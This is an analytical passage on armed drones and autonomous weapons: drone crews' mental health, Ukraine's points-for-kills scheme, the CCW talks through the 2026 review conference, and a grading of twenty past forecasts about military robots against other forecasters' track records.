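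### Killing by screen

Alston (2010), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, mainly criticised governments for stretching the law to justify targeted killings. His best-known remark was about drone crews, who were thousands of miles from the people they killed. He feared that a "PlayStation" mentality "could develop", according to a BBC passage quoted in Truthdig's *U.N. Official*, but he did not claim to have found one.

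Singer had already heard evidence for and against this forecast. One young pilot told him that killing enemy troops from afar was "like a video game". Another described directing attacks for 12 hours and then talking to his child about homework within 20 minutes of leaving work. Singer also said that drone crews had higher rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than many of the units in Iraq, which suggests that they were not emotionally detached from the killing.

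Later surveys found lower rates than that comparison suggests. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, who did research for the US Air Force, reported in 2014 that 4.3 per cent of the 1,084 drone operators they surveyed had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. Other studies had found rates of 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment. In a later survey of 715 drone crew members, the figure was about 6 per cent. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft and found no significant difference in mental health problems after allowing for age, experience and earlier diagnoses. Medical records probably miss some cases, because pilots who report a problem may have to stop flying.

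These PTSD rates are a poor measure of detachment, because a low rate could mean either that crews do not care or that people who are in no danger are less likely to develop PTSD. Moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame over something a person did or witnessed and believes was wrong, is closer to what Alston had in mind. It has no agreed diagnostic threshold, so there is no rate for drone crews that compares well with the PTSD figures. Crews do have reasons to feel it, since they may watch a man for days, see him with his family, and keep filming after the missile hits, when the pilot of a fast jet would usually have left.

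There is some evidence of the attitude Alston feared. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through the Afghan province of Uruzgan. The transcript shows the crew looking eagerly for weapons and playing down reports of children. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed as many as 23 civilians. An Army investigation called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". But people close to a target can be callous too. In 2007 the crew of an Apache helicopter in Baghdad joked over the radio during an attack that killed about a dozen people, including two Reuters employees.

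Researchers could test this directly by showing the same ambiguous targets to trained crews, some in a cockpit simulator and others at a drone console, and comparing how often they fired. If the console crews fired sooner or on weaker evidence, and did the same in real operations, the screen would be a likely cause. Without that comparison, orders, training and the choice of recruits could explain any difference.

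### FPV pilots and the points scheme

FPV pilots also kill through a screen, but they are not safe. Most work within about 20 km of the front, and both armies hunt them because a trained pilot is harder to replace than a drone. Their cameras often show a man's face just before the explosion. There is no known survey of them on the scale of Chappelle's. In interviews with journalists, some pilots compare the work to a computer game, while others say they keep seeing the men they killed. The Russian pilots who hunted civilians in Kherson show how cruel people at a screen can be, but they may have been following orders.

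Ukraine has made drone units' work look more like a game. Under a scheme that began in 2024, units upload video of their hits and, once officials have checked it, earn points to spend on drones and other equipment in an online market called Brave1. In 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points and damaging one earned 20. Killing a Russian soldier earned 6 points in the spring and 12 by the autumn, while capturing one with the help of a drone earned 120.

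The digital ministry's official count of Russian soldiers hit by drones rose over the same period, from 16,262 in July to 33,019 in December, according to *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025* (Kabachynskyi, 2026). The counting rules are strict. If a drone flies into a dugout with seven soldiers inside and nobody records the bodies, none of them counts.

The largest monthly increase, 37 per cent, came in October, around the time the reward for hitting a soldier doubled. The higher reward may have led pilots to aim at infantry more often. But the army was also getting more drones, and more units were joining the scheme, so part of the increase may come from better reporting. The total for the last three months of the year was about 84,000, well short of the 100,000 in Kabachynskyi's headline.

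The scheme shows that a government can assign points to each death and that most of its drone units will take part. It is weak evidence of what the pilots feel, because the points buy equipment that the unit needs to survive, and a pilot who hates the work has as much reason to collect them as one who enjoys it. Some soldiers who spoke to the BBC in 2025 found the scheme a useful way to replace lost drones, but one complained about a habit of turning everything into profit, even death. The scheme also requires video, so somebody has to look closely at the bodies.

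A points system can also reward restraint, since capturing a soldier earned ten times as many points as killing one. Nobody has published a comparison of how units treat wounded or surrendering men before and after a change in the points, which would be better evidence of detachment.

### Grades

The threshold claim has two columns because the evidence on single strikes is much better than the evidence on wars.

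| Part | Easier to order strikes | Easier to start wars | "PlayStation mentality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Borne out: the United States made hundreds of strikes in countries where it would not have sent troops | Not gradable: Azerbaijan is a possible case, but there is no clear one | Partly borne out: some crews were callous, others were distressed |
| Mechanism | Partly borne out: low risk helped presidents avoid Congress, but its effect on voters is doubtful | Not borne out: Azerbaijan and Russia accepted heavy losses | Not gradable: nobody has separated the effect of the screen from that of orders and training |
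| Timing | Not gradable: no date | Not gradable: no date | Not gradable: no date |
| Scale | Not gradable: no figure | Not gradable: no figure | Not gradable: no figure |
| Actor | Borne out: mainly the United States, with remotely piloted drones | Not gradable | Partly borne out: American crews, but the worst known cases were Russian pilots near the front |

Singer was better calibrated in 2009, when he wrote "may", than in 2012, when he made a flat statement that the Syrian episode contradicted within two years. Alston's wording was cautious enough to be consistent with a few bad cases. Sharkey's "so much easier" could refer to the politics or the psychology of killing, and the evidence for the political claim is stronger.

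## The call for international law before deployment

The people who expected robots to make killing easier also asked governments to act early. In his winter 2008 newsletter article, Sharkey called for international discussion and legislation on "how, where and when" armies could use autonomous robots, a request for limits more than a ban. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which he co-founded in 2009, went further and proposed to prohibit armed autonomous systems, limit the range and weapons of drones with human operators, and keep nuclear weapons off all uncrewed machines.

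Sharkey's phrase "before it is too late" contains a forecast that, without early law, armies would deploy the weapons first and then be hard to stop. He reasoned that the weapons would arrive piecemeal, leaving the world "sleepwalking" into their use.

### From a Pentagon directive to Geneva

The Pentagon wrote the first detailed national policy. Its Directive 3000.09, of 21 November 2012, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not ban autonomous weapons, but a service that wanted one needed approval from senior officials before developing it and again before fielding it, with some exceptions, such as the defence of crewed ships and bases. A revision in January 2023 kept the phrase and the approval requirement.

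International talks began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum that restricts certain weapons. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the members then set up a formal group. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles.

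The UN General Assembly decides by majority but cannot impose a treaty. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4 for its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked for a report. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The United States had voted for the milder 2023 resolution.

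### What the 2026 conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus. The experts will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. The conference left open whether the instrument will be legally binding, but the experts must recommend a legal form in their report, including whether members should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

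This is a small advance on the previous mandate. In 2023 the members asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The experts can now write the instrument itself. But some countries would not accept the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to the conference president, Julien Thöni, in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

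According to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Russia had blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, and the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He also said the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence. Russia opposes a binding treaty and argues that existing law is enough.

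The United States also opposes a treaty. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text, arguing that governments could update this faster than a treaty. It also argued that autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians" if armies use them appropriately, as quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

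Sharkey warned in 2008 that military publicists would use the promise of a robot with an "artificial conscience" to quiet opposition to premature weapons. The American argument is similar but relies on existing practice instead of a future invention. It may well be true of some precision weapons, but without published error rates, outsiders cannot check whether it is true of software that chooses targets.

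About 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 worldwide. Fewer had said they were ready to start negotiating, though by WILPF's count the number rose from just over 40 at the beginning of the experts' March session to over 70 by its end. Seven of the strongest supporters, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft protocol within a year.

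The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a treaty, but one that would ban only some autonomous weapons. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes to prohibit those that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. For the rest, it would limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use, so an anti-missile gun like Phalanx could stay in service.

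A treaty binds only the countries that join it. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to binding ones and wanted every country with the technology to take part. Its neighbours Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution, so a protocol without them would not restrict the weapons nearest to Japan. Supporters of a treaty answer that the CCW's consensus rule gives those countries a veto over everyone else. Some are prepared to negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

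A binding text might also not apply to the weapons already in use. The experts' report of September 2026 excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the time. This exclusion covers ordinary terminal guidance, and Russia could argue that it also covers the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, because a human had chosen the petrol station.

### Talks and deployment

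| Year | Talks and rules | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Robot arms control committee founded | The Harpy has attacked radars without an operator's approval for years |
| 2014 | First CCW expert meeting | Armed drones have human operators |
| 2019–20 | Eleven non-binding principles | Kargu-2 in Libya, autonomous use unproven |
| 2023 | Experts asked for "elements" | Piloted FPV drones spread in Ukraine |
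| 2025 | CCW annual meeting lasts 31 minutes | Ukraine describes Russia's V2U, which has no equipment for an operator |
| 2026 | Experts asked for an instrument by 2028 | A Molniya kills three people; Ukraine tests similar weapons |

The diplomats produced no binding rule in the roughly eleven years between their first meeting and the public description of the V2U. The 31-minute meeting recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* was an unusually short annual session, not a meeting of the experts. Even so, the talks took up only a few weeks in most years.

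Deployment did come before law, as Sharkey feared, but governments were aware of the danger. They had discussed these weapons almost every year, and campaigners at those meetings had described the danger in detail. The main reason there was no treaty is that several military powers did not want one, and the forum let each of them block it.

It is less clear that deployment will be hard to reverse. The United States already opposed negotiations in 2023, before anyone had documented such weapons in use in Ukraine, so deployment did not cause its opposition. Most countries agreed in 1997 to give up landmines, which had been in use for generations. But some European countries are now leaving that treaty because of the threat from Russia.

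| Part | Without early law, deployment comes first | Deployment is then hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Borne out: Russia has used such weapons and there is no treaty | Not gradable: use is recent and still limited |
| Mechanism | Partly borne out: the change was piecemeal, but governments saw it coming | Not gradable: opposition to a treaty came before deployment |
| Timing | Not gradable: "too late" has no date | Not gradable |
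| Scale | Not gradable: no figure | Not gradable |
| Actor | Partly borne out: Sharkey pointed mainly to the United States, but Russia provides the clearest case | Not gradable |

The deadline has also moved. In November 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for binding rules "before it is too late", eighteen years after Sharkey used the same words. The ICRC wrote in June that autonomous weapons were "already a reality", but that they would be far harder to contain once armies had deployed them widely. That may be right, since armies can give up a few types of drone more easily than a whole arsenal, but a warning can't be proved wrong if its deadline moves each time it passes.

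The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a firmer deadline of 2026 for a binding treaty. By March, according to ThePrint, the chair of the expert group had said governments would realistically miss that deadline, and they did.

### Whether the warnings changed anything

The clearest effect of the call for international law was the talks that followed. Members of the robot arms control committee helped to start the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began work in April 2013 with Sharkey as one of its main speakers. That November the CCW took up the subject. Governments might have started talks without the campaigners, but no army was then asking for a treaty, and probably no one else would have pressed for one so soon.

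The Pentagon's directive is a more doubtful case. Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban two days before the directive appeared, but such directives take many months to prepare, so the report cannot have prompted it. Sharkey, Sparrow and Arkin had been arguing in public for years, and may have influenced the officials who drafted it. The officials also had their own reason to act, because Patriot missile batteries in Iraq had shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. The directive's stated purpose was to reduce the risk of unintended attacks.

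Company refusals had a visible but mostly temporary effect. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on Maven, and Asaro helped write an open letter from academics supporting them. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, saying current AI was not reliable enough. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's reason resembles Sharkey's but may not have come from him. One supplier's refusal cannot stop an army from using such weapons if it can buy a similar model elsewhere or, as Russia did, put a civilian computer in a cheap drone.

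The warnings probably had more influence on how governments talk. The British campaign group Article 36 began to promote the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, while the United States preferred "human judgment". The experts' draft in early 2026 combined the two in a call for "context appropriate human judgment and control". On 24 November the ICRC (2026) published a speech to the Security Council in which ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric said that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control.

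A soldier or an engineer can cite such wording when refusing an order or a contract. But an army can satisfy it with very little effort. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has exercised some human judgement, and there is no agreement on how much is enough. The talks also left out the committee's proposal to limit drones with human operators, which have killed far more people than autonomous ones.

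### When a warning works

A successful warning can look like a false alarm because the harm it predicted never happens, as with blinding lasers. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a laser weapon that could damage soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was planning to buy one that fitted on a rifle. After years of pressure from the ICRC and others, the CCW adopted a protocol that October against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted weapon. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol. Armies have not blinded thousands of soldiers, and the cancelled programme is evidence that the warning had an effect. The case is a weaker guide to autonomous weapons, because armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. They had other ways to stop a soldier, and they kept lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Software that chooses targets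 solves a serious military problem, jamming, and an army can add it to a drone without changing how the drone looks from outside.

For armed robots, comparable evidence would be an army that had a working autonomous weapon and the money to buy it, but chose not to. Documents from the time would have to show that officials gave the legal or moral objections as a reason. Statements made years later would be weaker evidence, because a ministry that cancelled a weapon for being unreliable may later claim it acted on principle. It would also help to know whether armies that faced little public criticism deployed similar weapons sooner.

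That last comparison gives the warnings some support, since Russia, where campaigners have little influence, went furthest first. But Russia also had a technical reason, because it lacked a satellite link as good as Ukraine's. The long delay before 2025 does not show that the campaign held armies back either, because until recently a computer that could recognise a lorry was too expensive to put in a drone that cost a few hundred dollars, and human pilots did the job well enough.

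The Pentagon's weapon review records and its files on LOCAAS, a target-seeking munition that never entered service, would be good places to look for a decision to reject a weapon. No known published document from either source gives the warnings as a reason for stopping a weapon, so there is not yet a good case that the warnings prevented one.

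## What separated the accurate warnings from the overstated ones

The table lists the grades for twenty claims about armed robots, including forecasts by planners, developers and sceptics. A dash means that part of a claim cannot be graded. Where a timing grade improved between the five-year deadline and December 2026, the table gives the later grade.

| Who and when | Claim | Direction | Mechanism | Timing | Scale | Actor |
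|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress and the US Army, 2000 | A third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015 | Partly | Not | Not | Not | Not |
| Sparrow and Sharkey, 2007–08 | An American robot army by 2012 or 2015 | Partly | Partly | Not | Not | Not |
| Canton, 2008 | 2,000 robots to 150 soldiers within a decade | Partly | – | Not | Not | – |
| Sharkey, Singer and Altmann, 2008–10 | A robot arms race | Borne out | Borne out | Partly | – | Partly |
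| Sharkey, 2008 | Robots replace suicide bombers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not | Partly |
| Gilli and Gilli, 2016 | Drone warfare spreads slowly, among rich states | Not | Partly | Not | Not | Not |
| Horowitz and colleagues, 2016 | Drones will not soon remake war | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Borne out |
| Sparrow, 2007 | Humans eventually give up the decision to fire | Borne out | Partly | Not | – | Partly |
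| Sharkey, 2008 | The same, piecemeal | Borne out | Borne out | Partly | – | Partly |
| Sharkey, 2008 | Machines cannot recognise ordinary objects | Not | – | – | – | – |
| Sharkey, 2009 | Machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians for decades | – | Partly | – | – | Partly |
| Sharkey, 2008 | No objective measure of proportionality | Borne out | Borne out | – | – | – |
| Arkin, 2008–09 | Robots ultimately behave better than soldiers | – | Partly | – | – | – |
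| Sparrow, 2007 | Nobody responsible for weapons that make their own decisions | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sparrow, 2007 | Nobody responsible when software advises people | Partly | Not | – | – | Partly |
| Asaro and Singer, 2008–09 | Strikes become easier to order | Borne out | Partly | – | – | Borne out |
| Asaro and Singer, 2008–09 | Wars become easier to start | – | Not | – | – | – |
| Alston, 2010 | A "PlayStation" mentality | Partly | – | – | – | Partly |
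| Sharkey, 2008 | Without early law, deployment comes first | Borne out | Partly | – | – | Partly |
| Sharkey, 2008 | Deployment is then hard to reverse | – | – | – | – | – |

### Which parts were right

Twenty claims with five parts each make 100 entries, and 42 of them are dashes.

| Part | Borne out | Partly | Not | Not gradable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Mechanism | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
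| Timing | 0 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Scale | 0 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Actor | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Forecasters were best at predicting direction. Of the 15 claims with a gradable direction, 13 were at least partly right. Nobody was fully right about timing or scale, and most avoided committing to either. With half a mark for each part graded "partly" right, direction scores 0.63, mechanism 0.50, actor 0.46, timing 0.22 and scale 0.08. The average over the 58 gradable parts is 0.44.

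On the same scale, the fifteen warnings score 0.53, and the five claims by people who were not warning of anything score 0.26. Part of this gap exists because the warners gave fewer dates and numbers that could turn out wrong. Without timing and scale, the scores are 0.59 and 0.36. The 0.36 is based on only eleven grades, and half of its marks come from Horowitz and colleagues, so the gap is weak evidence that warners predict more accurately than other people.

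### Lasting incentives

Nine of the claims rested on an incentive likely to outlast any one government or weapons programme, such as falling prices, jammed radio links or the wish to spare soldiers. These are the two robot army claims from Congress and its critics, the arms race, the terrorist drones, both forecasts about the decision to fire, both about the threshold for using force, and the claim that deployment would come before law. Of the eight with a gradable direction, five were borne out, three were partly borne out and none failed. Of the seven other claims with a gradable direction, one was borne out, four were partly borne out and two failed.

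The accurate claim without an incentive behind it was Sharkey's point about proportionality, which depends on the lack of an agreed measure.

Incentives were much less useful for predicting dates. Armies want to spare their soldiers as much as they did in 2000, but the forecasts of a robot army were wrong about when it would come, how large it would be and who would build it. Forecasters also expected this desire to make wars easier to start, but the attackers lost thousands of their own soldiers in the wars that best fit that prediction, those in Azerbaijan and Ukraine.

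The sceptics generally did better when they reasoned from incentives than from obstacles. Horowitz and colleagues got their best grade for predicting who would use drones. They reasoned that autocrats had an incentive to use them because they would need fewer soldiers willing to shoot at their own people. Gilli and Gilli expected obstacles, mainly cost and organisation, to hold countries back more than they did.

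Developers sometimes made promises they had incentives to break. Popular Science's *Robots Go to War* (2005) described a "party line" that a human would always be in the loop before a robot killed. No American ground robot is known to have killed without a human in the loop, but the promise covered only American machines. Russia had made no such promise and had a strong reason to remove the operator.

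### Dates from other people's plans

Three claims relied on dates from people who were building or buying the machines: the target set by Congress, the robot army that Sparrow and Sharkey took from American plans, and Sparrow's list of autonomous weapons expected by 2017. The timing was wrong in all three. Of the six other claims with gradable timing, four were partly borne out. The other two, Canton's and Gilli and Gilli's, failed even though they did not rely on such dates.

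Developers missed even dates that were only two or three months away. Early in 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 armed SWORDS robots to Iraq in March or April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Only three arrived, in 2007, about two years late.

*A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to the Battlefield* (Weiner, 2005) reported that the Pentagon also expected robots to be a major fighting force in less than a decade. When that decade ended, in February 2015, the three SWORDS were still the only armed ground robots the Army was known to have sent to war. A longer extract from the same article, in scastile's *Robot Soldiers* (2005), includes a more cautious estimate from Robert Finkelstein, who ran a robotics company and supported the project. He thought a robot that could look, think and fight like a soldier might not exist before 2035. Future Intelligence's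 *Robot warriors take over the battlefield* (2006) gave 2035 as the planned date for the first completely autonomous robot soldiers. That date may or may not prove right, but it is twenty years later than the one Sharkey chose to quote.

Sceptics of the Army's programme were more accurate. In December 2007, soldiers at Fort Bliss in Texas were trying out the first pieces of a plan then priced at $200 billion (Klein 2007). Critics quoted by Small Wars Journal warned that the money was going into "exotic technology that may never come to fruition". Sixteen months later, Gates moved to cancel the plan's crewed vehicles, and most of the rest never reached the troops.

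People can also distort plans when they repeat them. Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, wrote that Congress had required robots to replace a third of ground vehicles and deep-strike aircraft by 2010. Congress had set a goal rather than a requirement, and its date for ground vehicles was 2015.

Developers sometimes meet their dates. The tests of Crusher, the five-metre robot vehicle, finished on schedule in 2008. But those tests involved one machine and were already funded, whereas the robot army needed dozens of technologies to work together and Congress to pay for them for fifteen years.

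### Obstacles that seemed permanent

Only two claims got the direction of change wrong, and both assumed that an existing obstacle would last. Sharkey wrote as if robots would remain unable to recognise ordinary objects, but computer vision improved greatly soon afterwards. Gilli and Gilli thought that few countries could fly drones far because few owned communications satellites, but Ukraine rented satellite service from Starlink.

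Two other claims of this kind still hold. There is no objective measure of proportionality, and no known weapon can reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The claim about proportionality will probably continue to hold because the obstacle is legal and moral, and a commander cannot use better sensors to work out how many deaths a target is worth. Telling soldiers from civilians is partly an engineering problem, so that forecast could still fail.

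Some supporters of military robots also expected limits on the machines' intelligence to last. In CounterVortex's *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*, Arkin said that engineers could not make battlefield robots as generally intelligent as soldiers and that the robots would be "more like dogs". That still fairly describes the robots armies use, but his claim about what engineers can build is less certain. Altmann's forecast that artificial intelligence would not reach the level of human reasoning held until 2020, but looks much less certain for the years to 2030.

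Sharkey was wrong about robot vision even though artificial intelligence was his own field, and right about the arms trade, which was outside it. He knew how poor robot vision was in 2008, which may have made it harder for him to imagine a method that did not yet work.

### Wrong machines and wrong users

Most forecasters imagined the wrong machine or the wrong user. Of the 13 claims whose predicted actor could be graded, three were wrong and eight were only partly right. Forecasters expected large American vehicles and advanced aircraft, but much of the change came from Turkish exports and cheap drones built from hobby parts.

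Mistakes about the actor were too common to explain much, since four of the six claims that got the direction right were only partly right about the actor. But none of the three claims that were wholly wrong about the actor got the direction fully right, so the size of the mistake may matter.

People who mocked the warnings made a similar mistake. In 2009 the British government warned that terrorists might use robots to plant bombs or replace suicide bombers, and that robots resembling people might serve as "human proxies". In *Movie-Plot Threat Alert*, Schneier (2009) said he was sure he had seen this in films. If he meant the humanoid robots, he has been right to dismiss the threat so far, since no terrorist group is known to have used one. But the government had also raised the simpler idea of robots carrying bombs, and seven years later the Islamic State was dropping explosives from shop-bought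 drones. The Register had made the same mistake about Sharkey in 2008, when it joked about killer androids and treated his £250 drone as part of the joke.

*I for one welcome our new robotic overlords* (2008), a more careful sceptical piece from the NESS, said machines were unlikely to take over the world this century but agreed with Sharkey that they might pose "a credible risk in the near future". The wording is too vague to grade fully, but a reader who believed it would have been better prepared than a reader of The Register.

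### Moral conclusions inside forecasts

Five claims contain a moral or legal judgement that no event can settle: Sparrow's two about responsibility, Sharkey's one about proportionality, and Sharkey's two about acting before it is "too late". Only 8 of the 25 parts of these claims can be graded, compared with 50 of the 75 parts of the other claims.

Mixing forecasts with moral argument did not make them wrong more often. Two of the five mixed forecasts got the direction right, and none has failed outright. In his winter 2008 article, Sharkey put the arms race, piecemeal deployment and the robots' poor vision on a single page, followed by a call for legislation. The first two forecasts did well and the third did not, although all three supported the same moral argument. He also faulted autonomous robots for being "not under control of the chain of command". An army could agree that this describes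 how the machines work and still deny that it matters morally, as long as an officer decides where to send them.

Developers also mixed claims about what robots could do with judgements about whether they would be better than humans. Gordon Johnson, of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, told Weiner that robots would do "a better job than humans" because they do not get hungry or afraid. That claim can't be graded without defining "better", which depends on what the job includes. Simpson and Müller kept the technical question separate when they wrote that it was feasible for robots to tell armoured from unarmoured vehicles within a decade, a forecast that people can check even if they disagree about the ethics.

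### How much depends on the grader

All five explanations came after the outcomes were known, and anyone who looks at twenty results for long enough will find patterns in them. The claims are also linked, since Sharkey made or shared nine of the twenty and the first two rows of the table depend on the same cancelled programme.

The incentive explanation looks the most useful, but it rests on few claims. If incentives made no difference to accuracy, the chance that at least five of the six claims that got the direction right would be among the eight incentive claims is about 1 in 12. With five explanations to try, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck is about 1 in 3, and that calculation treats the claims as independent, which they are not.

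The result also depends on two grades that another grader could reasonably change. The first is for Sharkey's claim about objects. He gave no date, so another grader might say that he was describing the robots of 2008 and made no forecast. That grader would change the "not" for direction to a dash.

The second is the forecast that humans would give up the decision to fire. Its direction is graded "borne out" because software has taken over more and more of the attack. A stricter grader would lower the grade to "partly" because armies still rarely let software choose targets. The grades in Sparrow's and Sharkey's rows would then have to change in the same way, because they rest on the same evidence.

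With both changes, the score for direction falls only from 0.63 to 0.61, and the overall average from 0.44 to 0.43. The five parts stay in the same order. But the incentive explanation becomes much weaker. Only three of its eight claims have a fully accurate direction, compared with one of the other six, and a split at least that favourable would happen by chance about two times in five. Gilli and Gilli is the only clear case left for the explanation about permanent obstacles. So the finding that people foresaw direction better than dates is fairly robust, but the reasons some did better than others are much less certain.

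Graders can disagree far more than this. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis put the futurist Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 86 per cent, a widely repeated figure based on a list of 147 predictions. The programmer Luu checked the list Diamandis had linked to and put it at 7 per cent. Luu also concluded that the more accurate forecasters he studied knew their subject deeply and learned from earlier mistakes. But he acknowledges that he picked those forecasters from memory because they had good records, and Sharkey's errors about computer vision are a counterexample to his conclusion.

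A better test would use new forecasts. Someone would record now which ones are based on a lasting incentive and which repeat a date given by a company, and other people would grade them in ten or twenty years without seeing those labels.

### Other forecasters' records

Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.76 for military technology, far above the 0.44 for the claims about robots. Much of the difference probably comes from how the claims were graded. One of their statements was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned by 2020. Six of the eight experts who assessed it gave it full marks, which is reasonable because working prototypes existed. Congress's target for uncrewed combat vehicles failed in the same period because the Army never put such vehicles into service.

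Kott and Perconti had a good reason to test forecasts of the technology itself, since whether an army uses a weapon depends on wars and politics. But the accuracy they report changes with the measure. It is 81 per cent if a forecast only has to be half true, and 89 per cent if it only has to point to a line of research that still looks promising.

The forecasts Kott and Perconti studied were most accurate about sensing, at 0.95, and least accurate about weapons that fire at visible targets, at 0.50. The researchers suggest that information technology is easier to forecast, and cite a review by Albright (2002) of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communications came true, compared with less than half in other fields. Sharkey, however, was least accurate about sensing. He reasoned from what the robots of 2008 could not do, whereas the forecasters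 in Kott and Perconti's study mostly expected sensors and software to keep improving.

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at Brookings, supplied 33 of the statements in that study, more than any other source. In a 2000 book, he rated 29 kinds of military technology by how much he expected them to advance by 2020: 19 were rated moderate, eight high, and two, computer hardware and computer software, revolutionary. When he graded the book in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018), he left 19 of the 29 ratings unchanged. In a companion paper, O'Hanlon (2018) called his estimates "mostly correct".

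He revised all eight of his "high" ratings, lowering seven, including chemical sensors and laser communications, to moderate and raising robotics to revolutionary. He also raised missiles and radar from moderate to high. By his own revised ratings, a forecaster who had rated all 29 technologies "moderate" would have been right 24 times, five more than he was. But that forecaster would have missed computers and robots, which mattered more than most of the rest combined.

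O'Hanlon gives two reasons for having underrated robotics. He had looked at each technology separately, so he did not foresee what small, cheap computers would do once engineers put them into many kinds of machine. Nor did he foresee how much the attacks of 11 September 2001 would increase the American military's incentive to use drones. The second reason supports the idea that incentives matter, but also shows that they can change suddenly. In 2018 he still thought robots had succeeded in "niche areas" and had generally not displaced older systems. The war in Ukraine has since made that judgement out of date.

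The research firm Arb graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who had no special knowledge of weapons. Its staff and contractors searched 475 files of the writers' nonfiction and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Most of these had no date, so Arb generally filled in the author's average.

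| Forecasts | Number | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti: military technology for 2020 | 81 | A tested prototype, a product on sale or trial use | 76% |
| O'Hanlon: advances from 2000 to 2020 | 29 | His rating unchanged in 2018 | 66% |
| Karnofsky: Clarke | 277 | The prediction came true | 47% |
| Karnofsky: Asimov | 52 | The same | 44% |
| Karnofsky: Heinlein | 60 | The same | 32% |

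(The figures for the three writers leave out ambiguous predictions.)

Together, the writers were right 44 per cent of the time, the same as the average score for the claims about armed robots. The match means very little, because the robot claims earn half marks for being partly right and the writers' predictions covered subjects ranging from telephones to rockets. The writers differed more on difficult predictions than they did overall. On the predictions that departed most from expectations, Asimov was right on 10 of 21, Clarke on 14 of 24 and Heinlein on 1 of 17.

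Karnofsky had a stake in the outcome, since he commissioned the study while arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about artificial intelligence seriously. But he seems right in his main conclusion that people often get 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions correct and sometimes state them with far more confidence than that. Overconfidence is easier to correct than inaccuracy, since forecasters only have to sound less sure.

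### How often alarms prove false

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports mostly describe hazards, such as asbestos, that governments were slow to act on. People who dismiss a warning often say that most alarms turn out to be false. For the reports' second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collected 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had overreacted to a health or environmental risk.

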